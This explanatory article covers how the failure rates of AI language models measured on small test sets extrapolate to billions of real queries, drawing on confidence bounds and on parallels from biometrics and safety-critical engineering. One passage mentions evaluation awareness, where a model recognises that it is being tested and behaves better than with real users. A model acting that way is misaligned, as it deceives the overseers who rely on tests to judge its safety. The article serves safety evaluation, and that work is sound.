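# Extrapolating AI failure rates from test sets to billions of queries

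## What does it mean to extrapolate a failure rate?

Extrapolating a failure rate means using the share of failures in a small test of an AI model to predict its failures in general use. Before developers release a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they send it a set of queries, grade the answers, and count how many show some undesired behaviour, for example giving instructions for making a poison. They use the count to help decide whether to release the model.

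Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). The newest official total for ChatGPT seems to date from August 2025, when OpenAI said that users were sending more than three billion messages a day (reported by CNBC and quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*).

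Today's number is probably higher. In July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to a study by OpenAI and university economists that National Review quotes. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report of an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer products. At the 2025 rate per user, they would send about 4.4 billion messages a day. That rate may have changed. People send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), but the 200 million users who joined in the two months before November would lower the average. Even in mid-2025, users sent roughly 29,000 messages a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal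 About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, a thousand-query test set corresponds to about a thirtieth of a second of use.

### The two basic formulas

The failure rate, p, is the share of queries from a stated source on which the model does the undesired thing. The query volume, n, is the number of queries a deployed model answers in a stated period, such as a day. An incident is one occurrence of the failure in real use, whether or not anyone notices it, so incidents may far outnumber complaints or news stories.

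If every query has the same chance p of producing a failure, the expected number of incidents is simply

expected incidents = n × p

The chance of at least one incident takes one more step. A single query passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the queries fail or pass independently of one another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and what remains is the chance that at least one does not:

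chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that a model fails on one query in a million. The table gives both quantities for several volumes.

| Query volume (n) | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

At a million queries the expected number of incidents is one, but the chance of at least one incident is only 63%. If the model answered a million queries a day, about 37% of days would have no incidents, 37% would have exactly one, and 26% would have two or more. These average to one incident a day. At a billion queries an incident is almost certain, since the chance of none is about 1 in 10^434.

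The two formulas are easy to confuse. For the million-query case, a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) approximates the chance of at least one harmful output as np, which is 1. That approximation holds only while np is small. At np = 0.01 the chance is 0.995%, close to the approximate 1%, but at np = 1 the chance is 63% and the approximation gives 100%. The footnote only motivates the paper, and the paper's method does not depend on it.

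The first row of the table describes a typical safety test. A developer who sends this model a thousand queries has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures, but at three billion queries a day the model would produce about 3,000 incidents daily. A test with no failures therefore supports an upper confidence bound, not a rate of zero. This bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence level, usually 95%.

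High volume makes random variation in the number of failures small relative to the total. If p were known to be exactly one in a million, a billion independent queries would produce between about 940 and 1,060 failures in 95 periods out of 100, which is within about 6% of the expected 1,000. But high volume doesn't reduce the effect of an error in p. If the true rate is ten times the estimate, the expected number of incidents is also ten times the forecast. At the scale of a large chatbot, nearly all the uncertainty about the count therefore comes from uncertainty about p.

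Only the second formula, for the chance of at least one incident, requires queries to fail independently. Real queries come in clumps, because people copy prompts from one another and software sends the same template repeatedly. Suppose a million queries consist of 1,000 templates, each sent 1,000 times, and each template has a one-in-a-million chance of being one that always fails, while the rest never fail. The expected number of incidents is still one, but the chance of any incident drops from 63% to about 0.1%, because each failing template causes 1,000 incidents.

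### What the formulas assume

Anyone who multiplies a test set's failure rate by the number of real queries assumes that the tested queries come from the same source as the real ones, that the model behaves the same way in both settings, that the grader is right, and that the test covered the kind of failure in question.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries are random draws from the same distribution. This isolates the effect of scale from any distribution shift, meaning a difference between the queries in the test and those in real use. They add that developers can partly close such a gap with data from a beta test, a trial release to a limited group, though this does not help with changes over time. One such change followed OpenAI's release of a new image tool in April 2026, when the share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, according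 to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

Safety test sets often aren't designed to resemble ordinary use. Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information and writing make up nearly 80% of conversations in ordinary use. Multiplying the failure rate on the harmful set by all three billion daily messages would therefore give a meaningless number. The right n is the number of real queries of the tested kind. If one message in 10,000 were a harmful request (an invented share), n would be 300,000 a day, and a failure rate of 1% on such requests would mean 3,000 incidents a day instead of 30 million. The failure rate also depends on how requests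 are worded. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewrites of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

The model in the test may also differ from the model in use. After the test, a developer may change its standing instructions, connect it to new tools, or add a filter that blocks some answers. The model may also have evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested, which is harder to spot. If this makes it behave better in the test than with real users, the measured p will be too low, however many queries the test contains.

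A grader is the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. In the StrongREJECT tests, the grader was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would have produced a different p from the same answers. When real failures are rare, occasional false alarms from the grader can make up much of the measured rate.

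The coverage assumption is the simplest. A failure rate measured on requests for poison recipes can't be used to estimate how often the model invents a court case or deletes a user's files, however many poison queries the test includes.

### Count, chance and worst query

A forecast may predict the number of incidents, the chance of at least one, or the single query most likely to produce one. Which of these matters depends on the harm. The number of incidents is the natural choice when each failure does a user little harm, such as a wrong date in a summary, but a developer wants to know the chance of at least one when a single failure could be catastrophic.

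The worst query calls for a further concept. A language model ordinarily picks its words partly at random, so the same query can yield a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that this fixed query, asked once, produces the undesired behaviour. If the n queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one incident becomes

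1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. Their term worst-query risk denotes the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.

Two hypothetical models show that an average failure rate does not determine this maximum. The first has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every query. The second fails every time on one query in a million and never fails on the rest. Both have the same failure rate, the same expected count, and the same 63% chance of an incident over a million independently drawn queries. But the first model's worst-query risk is one in a million at any volume, while the second's is very likely to reach 100% within a few million queries. Someone who finds the bad query can then reuse it and share it, which will also raise the number of incidents because the queries no longer arrive by chance.

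Real models lie between these extremes, and a test that takes one answer per query may not show where. Angell and colleagues first took a single answer to each of the 313 harmful requests with randomness switched off, so the model always chose the most likely next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they switched randomness on and sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, another small model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Many requests that looked safe in the first test therefore had a small elicitation probability above zero. The larger percentages are not failure rates in the sense of p, because each request had 10,000 chances to produce a harmful answer.

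Some of that rise could come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 answers per request it would flag 63% of safe requests at least once. The Olmo-3-7B result is evidence against this being the main explanation, because the same grader checked just as many answers per request and flagged none for more than 80% of the requests.

### The vocabulary of biometrics

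Biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by their faces, fingerprints or irises, has faced the same problem for decades. Engineers test a matching program on a small database, and operators later run it against millions of people. Its record lets us compare what the small tests implied with how the large systems performed.

Biometric systems do two jobs. In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity and the system compares that person with the stored record of the identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner's face. In one-to-many search, the person makes no claim. For example, the police may want to know whether an unknown man in a security camera picture is anyone they have on file. The database of enrolled people is called the gallery, or the watchlist if it belongs to the police, and the face, fingerprint or iris that the system searches against it is called the probe.

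The program computes a similarity score for each comparison. Two photographs of the same person are rarely identical, because lighting, age and camera angle change how a face looks, so the operator has to set a threshold score above which the program reports a match. The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that a single comparison of two different people scores above the threshold.

Searches have their own error rates. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one match. Since a search may make one comparison for each person in the gallery, the FPIR can be far higher than the same program's FMR. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the chance that a search for someone who is in the gallery fails to find them.

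If the operator raises the threshold, fewer strangers score high enough to match, but more genuine pairs fall short. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a camera scans 100,000 passers-by who are not on a watchlist and 100 who are. At a low threshold, with an FPIR of 1% and an FNIR of 2%, the police would get about 1,000 false alerts and miss two of the people they want. At a higher threshold, with an FPIR of 0.1% and an FNIR of 5%, they would get about 100 false alerts and miss five. The program is the same in both cases, so one can't judge it by a low FPIR without knowing the FNIR at the same threshold.

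## How much can a small test say about a rare failure?

How precisely a test can estimate the failure rate p depends mostly on how many failures it finds, and when failures are rare, it often finds none.

### No failures in m tests

Suppose a developer sends a model m independent queries and sees no failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

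(1 − p)^m = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so the bound simplifies to

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a disaster with a procedure and might assume the risk is zero. Other confidence levels change only the multiplier, which is 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. These figures come from *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology* (Iyer, 2015), a set of slides by a statistician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The approximation works well for about 30 or more tests. With ten clean tests, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

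A thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate from zero to 0.3%, or from zero to 3 million incidents in a billion queries. The 95% is a property of the method. If the true rate were 0.3%, all thousand tests would pass only about one time in twenty. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a rate below 0.3%, because that chance also depends on how plausible such rates were before the test.

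To show that the expected number of incidents in a billion queries is below one, a developer needs to bound the failure rate at one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion test queries with no failures. In general, the test has to be three times as large as the query volume. If the developer wants the chance of even a single incident to be at most 5%, the test has to be about 58 times the query volume, because the expected number of incidents must then be about 0.05 instead of 1.

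Such a test is also hard to pass. Iyer's example is a fingerprint or face matcher with a claimed false match rate of 0.1%. Demonstrating that rate takes at least 3,000 comparisons without an error, but a matcher with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would pass that test only 5% of the time. Even a matcher with a tenth of that error rate would fail 26% of the time. A developer who plans a test of the minimum size therefore needs a product far better than the standard to be likely to pass.

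### A few failures

The error bars in most reports on language models come from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For k failures in m tests, with an observed rate of k/m = r, the usual 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/m)

If the test finds no failures, r is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools. They argue that the method is acceptable with thousands of questions but misleading with fewer than a few hundred.

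For rare failures, even a thousand queries can be too few. If the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of thousand-query tests will find no failures and give an interval of zero width. The supposed 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The exact alternative is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing k or fewer failures, and its lower end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing k or more. The table gives the interval for a test of 1,000 independent queries.

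| Failures in 1,000 tests | 95% interval for the failure rate | Incidents in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.37% | 0 to 3.7 million |
| 1 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | 25,000 to 5.6 million |
| 3 | 0.06% to 0.87% | 620,000 to 8.7 million |
| 10 | 0.48% to 1.8% | 4.8 million to 18 million |
| 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 20 million to 43 million |

The first row gives 0.37% rather than the rule of three's 0.3% because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero failures, the lower end is zero and the true rate can't be below it, so the interval is a 97.5% upper bound, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Someone who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% at that end, which gives a bound of 3/m for no failures, 4.7/m for one, 6.3/m for two and 7.8/m for three.

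One failure in a test rules out a failure rate of zero, but the highest plausible rate is still about 220 times the lowest. With 30 failures, the highest is only about twice the lowest.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary. They prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every rate is equally likely. But their main simulation drew the true success rate evenly from 0 to 100%, which meant that few of the simulated models had rare failures. There is a good case for using the wider interval for a dangerous failure, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

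The Bayesian interval also behaves oddly when a test finds no failures. After 1,000 clean tests, the short program in Bowyer and colleagues' paper would return a lower limit of 0.0025%, which would imply at least 25,000 incidents in a billion queries. That limit comes from the starting assumption and from cutting off the lowest 2.5% of the probability.

Biometric testers have a rule of thumb called the rule of 30, proposed by the speech researcher George Doddington. Once a test has produced 30 errors, the true error rate should be within 30% of the measured rate, with 90% confidence. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, give the example of 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials. The observed rate is 1%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 1.3%. They ask for 11 errors for a margin of 50%, and at least 260 for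 a margin of 10%.

The rule is for planning how many trials to run. A tester who expects a failure rate of 0.1% would schedule 30,000 trials, and one who expects a failure once in a million queries would schedule 30 million. Iyer warns against using the rule to keep testing until the thirtieth error turns up, since the number of trials would then depend on chance.

### Prompts that share a template

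All these bounds require independent tests, but test writers often save work by reusing templates. They might fill each of 50 templates with 20 different names, chemicals or cities instead of writing 1,000 separate prompts. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others, so the remaining 19 add little information. Mansfield and Wayman describe the same problem in tests on people, where ten attempts by each of a hundred volunteers provide less information than one attempt by each of a thousand.

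Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (v − 1)ρ

Here v is the number of prompts per template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent tests.

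Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. He drew many 100-problem tests and measured how much a small model's score varied between them. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when the test used ten templates with ten problems from each. The ordinary 95% interval, which ignores templates, contained the true score in only 51% of the ten-template tests.

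The correlation ρ was about 0.74, so the design effect for ten problems per template is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7. A hundred such problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu widened the intervals by the square root of the design effect, they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

The formula predicted the growth in spread less accurately, giving a factor of 2.8 when the measured factor was 3.5. Qiu attributes the gap to the comparison test, which used a large share of a small pool of templates and therefore varied unusually little.

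The correlation also depends heavily on the test material. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software projects, it was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Correlation between prompts can greatly weaken the evidence from a safety test with no failures. If a test has 1,000 prompts from 50 templates, and results within each template have the same 0.74 correlation as the mathematics problems, the design effect is about 15. The test then provides about as much information as 66 independent queries, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 4.5%. For a billion queries of that kind, the upper bound would be about 45 million failures instead of 3 million.

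This figure is rough because harmful answers may cluster more or less than wrong sums do. We can't estimate ρ from the clean test, because its results don't vary, so the estimate has to come from earlier tests in which some prompts failed. Without such an estimate, the safest course is to count each template as one test, which here gives 50 tests and a bound of about 6%. Some forecasts of rare behaviour sample many answers to each query, but this has the same limitation, because it gives more information about the tested queries and little about the rest.

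A benchmark score can describe a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, or it can estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recent NIST guidance by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), calls the second generalized accuracy. A forecast of incidents needs generalized accuracy, because users will rarely send the exact questions in the test. Its uncertainty is larger because the estimate also depends on which questions the tester happened to choose.

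The NIST team recommends generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can estimate how difficult each question is. In NIST's trial with 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave more efficient estimates of uncertainty than simple averages. It is less useful for a failure nobody has seen, because a regression can't estimate differences in difficulty between questions that the language model always passes.

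In a separate draft on benchmark testing, open for comment until March 2026, NIST asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to apply results beyond their intended scope, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

### What a prior adds

Unlike a confidence bound, which uses only the test results, a Bayesian analysis also uses a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the test. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* tests. After *m* tests without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *m*), and the expected failure rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *m*).

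The prior can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%. In the paper's example, a doctor expected about the same risk as before and was 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, this doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

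Analysts who want to avoid such judgements often choose a prior meant to be neutral, but different neutral priors give different results when a test finds no failures. The table shows the results for 1,000 queries with no failures, using two neutral priors and a third based on a hypothetical record of one failure in 10,000 earlier tests.

| Prior | Expected incidents in a billion queries | 95% upper limit |
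|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): every rate equally likely | 1 million | 3 million |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5): the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice | 500,000 | 1.9 million |
| Beta(1, 9,999): one failure in 10,000 earlier tests | 91,000 | 270,000 |

Other symmetric Beta priors can make the expected number as small as you like. With Beta(0.01, 0.01) it is about 10,000. Winkler and colleagues point out that these priors are also implausible, because their symmetry puts half the probability on failure rates above 50%.

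Nearly all of the reassurance in the last row comes from the earlier record. The prior based on that record implied 100,000 incidents in a billion queries, and 1,000 clean results reduce that number by only 9%. Relying on the earlier record is reasonable if the 10,000 earlier tests were on nearly the same model with the same kind of queries. If they were on a predecessor with different training, the forecast assumes that the two models fail at similar rates, and the new test is too small to check that.

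Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about safety-critical software. For an observer with no prior knowledge, they derived a simple formula for the chance that a program which has run for some time without failure will go on doing so. In terms of queries, after m clean tests the chance that the next n queries are also clean is

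m/(m + n)

After 1,000 clean tests, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 queries will all pass, and about one chance in a million that the next billion will. In one of their examples, an engineer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The engineer must already believe, before testing, that the system has nearly an even chance of running that long without failure.

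A development method's good track record gives less support than one might expect for believing that its next product will meet its target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if the method has met its target in all of n past projects, an observer who began with no opinion should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product misses the target.

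A cautious bound can still mislead when it goes into a further calculation, which is a reason to prefer an honest prior. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Putting the rule-of-three bound on the false positive rate into Bayes' theorem gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while their own best estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. The bound was a cautiously high figure for the false positive rate, so it made the probability of illness far too low. A company that used an upper bound for the false alarm rate of its misuse detector would likewise be too ready to dismiss an alarm.

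### Many categories and many versions

Safety tests usually cover several kinds of failure. Suppose a developer runs a separate set of m queries for each of 20 categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each category is 3/m, but each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the true rates were all just above 3/m, the chance that at least one of the 20 independent sets would show no failures would be 64%.

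The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the 20 categories, which leaves 0.25% for each. Since −ln(0.0025) is 5.99, the bound for every category becomes about 6/m. With 1,000 queries per category, the developer can be 95% confident that all 20 rates are below 0.6%. The correction holds even if the results in different categories are related. The multiplier grows with the logarithm of the number of categories, so a thousand categories would raise the bound only to 9.9/m.

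No correction is necessary if the developer grades one set of m queries for all 20 kinds of failure at once. If none of the answers shows a failure of any kind, the rule of three puts the total failure rate below 3/m. No category can have a higher rate than the total, so each category's rate is below 3/m as well.

Choosing among versions of a model raises a similar problem. Suppose 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 0.5%, and a developer tests each on a separate set of 1,000 queries and keeps the one with the fewest failures. A typical version will fail about five times, but there is a 56% chance that the version kept will have failed once or not at all. Its measured rate would then be 0.1% or lower, at most a fifth of its true rate. A version with no failures would have an upper bound of 0.3%, which is still well below its true rate. The chance that at least one version has no failures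 is 12% with 20 versions and 49% with 100.

If all the versions answer the same queries, as is common, their scores tend to move together and luck matters less. In either case, the simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again on queries that weren't used to choose it. The ordinary 3/m then applies. A developer who can't afford a second test can apply the Bonferroni correction to the versions and use 6/m for the best of 20.

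That only works if the versions existed before the test. If engineers train the model on the prompts that failed, a later clean result may mean little more than that the model has learned those prompts, and no multiplier corrects for this.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced the same statistical problem decades ago, when software began to control aeroplanes. The usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

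In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

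Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how much a program improves as engineers fix its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers can be confident in the repaired program only after it has run for a long time without failure since the last change. Retraining a language model is also such a change, and it affects much more of the system than editing a line of code does.

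The best-known later version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report by the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that such cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The smallest figure comes from the rule of three. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article in the engineering press, quotes this figure from the report. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering that distance without a death.

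One reply, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), objects that the estimates of billions of miles from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. It proposes a method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with the bell curve in language-model tests, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution.

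Another option is to measure a more common outcome, such as injuries. In 2015 there were 78 injuries for every 100 million miles on American roads, according to testimony from RAND, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do. Extending this to deaths requires assuming that self-driving cars have the same ratio of deaths to injuries as human drivers, which may be wrong if they crash in different ways.

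Cheap computing is a better reply for language models. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that engineers can test much faster than anyone uses them. A system that receives one input a month but can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though others had cited them for one. What a test can establish depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required.

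Butler and Finelli's exception does not cover a chatbot, which receives tens of thousands of queries a second, but its developer can test many copies in parallel. If the chatbot receives three billion messages a day, the developer needs about nine billion tests without a failure to show that the failure will happen less than once a day on average. That is as many tests as three days of traffic, which would be expensive but would not take a million years. Showing that the failure will happen less than once a year requires as many tests as three years of traffic.

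The harder part is finding billions of independent, realistic queries and grading the answers correctly. Littlewood and Strigini observed in their own field that once the number of tests is no longer the limit, doubts about the test set-up and the method of judging answers matter more.

Engineers can also design a system so that no single component has to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and that plants relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reliability. The equivalent for a chatbot is a filter that checks its answers. If the model gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 10,000, only one query in 100 million should lead to harm. About 30,000 tests of each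 part without a failure would support those two rates.

But multiplying them is correct only if the filter catches the harmful answers that the model actually gives at least as well as it catches those in its own test. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with ordinary software in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version. Similarly, a request disguised well enough to get past a model's training may also get past its filter. To confirm the rate of one in 100 million directly, a developer would have to run about 300 million tests on the model and the filter together without a failure.

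## How do biometric errors grow with the size of the database?

A false match rate that looks negligible for a single comparison can mean a wrong name in almost every search of a large database.

### The binomial model

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, gives the standard model. If the software compares the probe separately with each of the N people in the gallery, and the comparisons are independent, then

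FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

This is the earlier formula for the chance of at least one incident, with the false match rate in place of the failure rate and the gallery size in place of the query volume. When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, it simplifies to

FPIR ≈ N × FMR

and a gallery ten times as large produces ten times as many false positives.

If the false match rate is one in a million, searching a database of 10,000 people for someone who isn't in it has a 1% chance of returning a stranger. The chance rises to 63% with a million people enrolled and 99.9994% with 12 million. A search of 12 million people would return 12 strangers on average.

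A matcher with that rate is good enough for one-to-one verification on a phone. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, according to *Face Recognition*, a 2026 talk by Patrick Grother of NIST.

To bring the FPIR down to 1% with 12 million people enrolled, an operator needs a false match rate of about one in 1.2 billion. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate takes 3.6 billion comparisons without a false match. Photographs of only 85,000 people make that many pairs, but each person appears in about 85,000 of them, so the comparisons are far from independent and the real bound is weaker than the rule implies.

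ROC, a face recognition company in Denver, argued at a NIST conference in 2025 that one-to-one benchmarks should start measuring accuracy at false match rates of one in 10 million and one in 100 million, though this would take a lot of data. Even at one in 100 million, the model gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 11% for a gallery of 12 million.

### Raising the threshold

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that operators usually choose the threshold to reach a particular FPIR, for example one that limits how many candidates human reviewers have to check. When the gallery grows, operators have to raise the threshold to keep the same FPIR, which causes more misses.

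*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), shows how large this effect is. NPL is the UK's measurement institute, and Corsight's software checks passers-by against a police watchlist. On five days in 2022, 401 volunteers walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. NPL later ran the video through the software with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. It added the volunteers' own photographs to the watchlist to count misses, and left them out to count false alerts.

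| Threshold | Enrolled volunteers missed | False alerts, 180,000 images (measured) | False alerts, 18,000 images (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 1 in 83 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 1 in 190 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 1 in 570 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 16.9% | none | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

Suppose a police force uses a threshold of 50 and a watchlist of 18,000, and expects a false alert for one passer-by in 1,900. If the watchlist grows to 180,000, the rate rises to one in 190. To get back to the old rate, the force has to raise the threshold to about 60, and it then misses 13.3% of the wanted people who walk past instead of 8.3%.

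NPL calculated the last column from a test of the full watchlist, dividing the result by ten, or by a hundred for a watchlist of 1,800. It also assumed that the share of misses would stay the same. The test therefore measures how many more misses a higher threshold causes, but NPL took the linear growth of false alerts from the binomial model without testing it. The rates at high thresholds are also rough, since the one for threshold 60 is based on two false alerts.

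How much a higher threshold increases misses depends on how much identifying information each record contains. NIST published results in May 2026 for an iris matcher with 500,000 people enrolled. Cutting the false positive identification rate (FPIR) from 1% to 0.1% raised misses from 1.2% to 11.3% when the matcher used one eye, but only from 0.51% to 0.61% when it used both. An operator would need to make this change if the gallery grew tenfold.

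### Differences between groups

The basic model uses one false match rate for everybody. In practice, face recognition software confuses some groups of people more often than others, and mostly confuses people with others of the same sex, age and origin. NIST therefore extends the model. Let FMR_ij be the rate at which people from group i falsely match enrolled people from group j, and n_j the number of people from group j in the gallery. When the false match rates are small, the FPIR for someone from group i is

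FPIR_i ≈ FMR_i1 × n_1 + FMR_i2 × n_2 + …

In matrix form this is FPIR = FMR · n, where FMR is a table with one row and one column for each group, and n is the list of group sizes in the gallery. The expected number of false positives is each group's FPIR times the number of searches for people from that group, summed over all groups.

A chart in Grother's talk shows the false match rates of one algorithm for men aged 20 to 35, at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Pairs of men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, the rate was about one in a million, the lowest on the chart. The table applies these rates to galleries of 1,000 men, using the exact formula because some of the sums are too large for the approximation.

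| Gallery | FPIR for a man born in Poland | FPIR for a man born in Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from Poland, 100 from Ghana | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| 500 from each | 2.1% | 28% |
| 100 from Poland, 900 from Ghana | 0.5% | 44% |

A forecast from the nominal rate would be 3% in all six cases. The overall FPIR also depends on the mix of searches. With 500 men from each country enrolled, it is 2.1% if all the searches are for men born in Poland, 28% if all are for men born in Ghana, and 15% if the searches are split evenly between the two.

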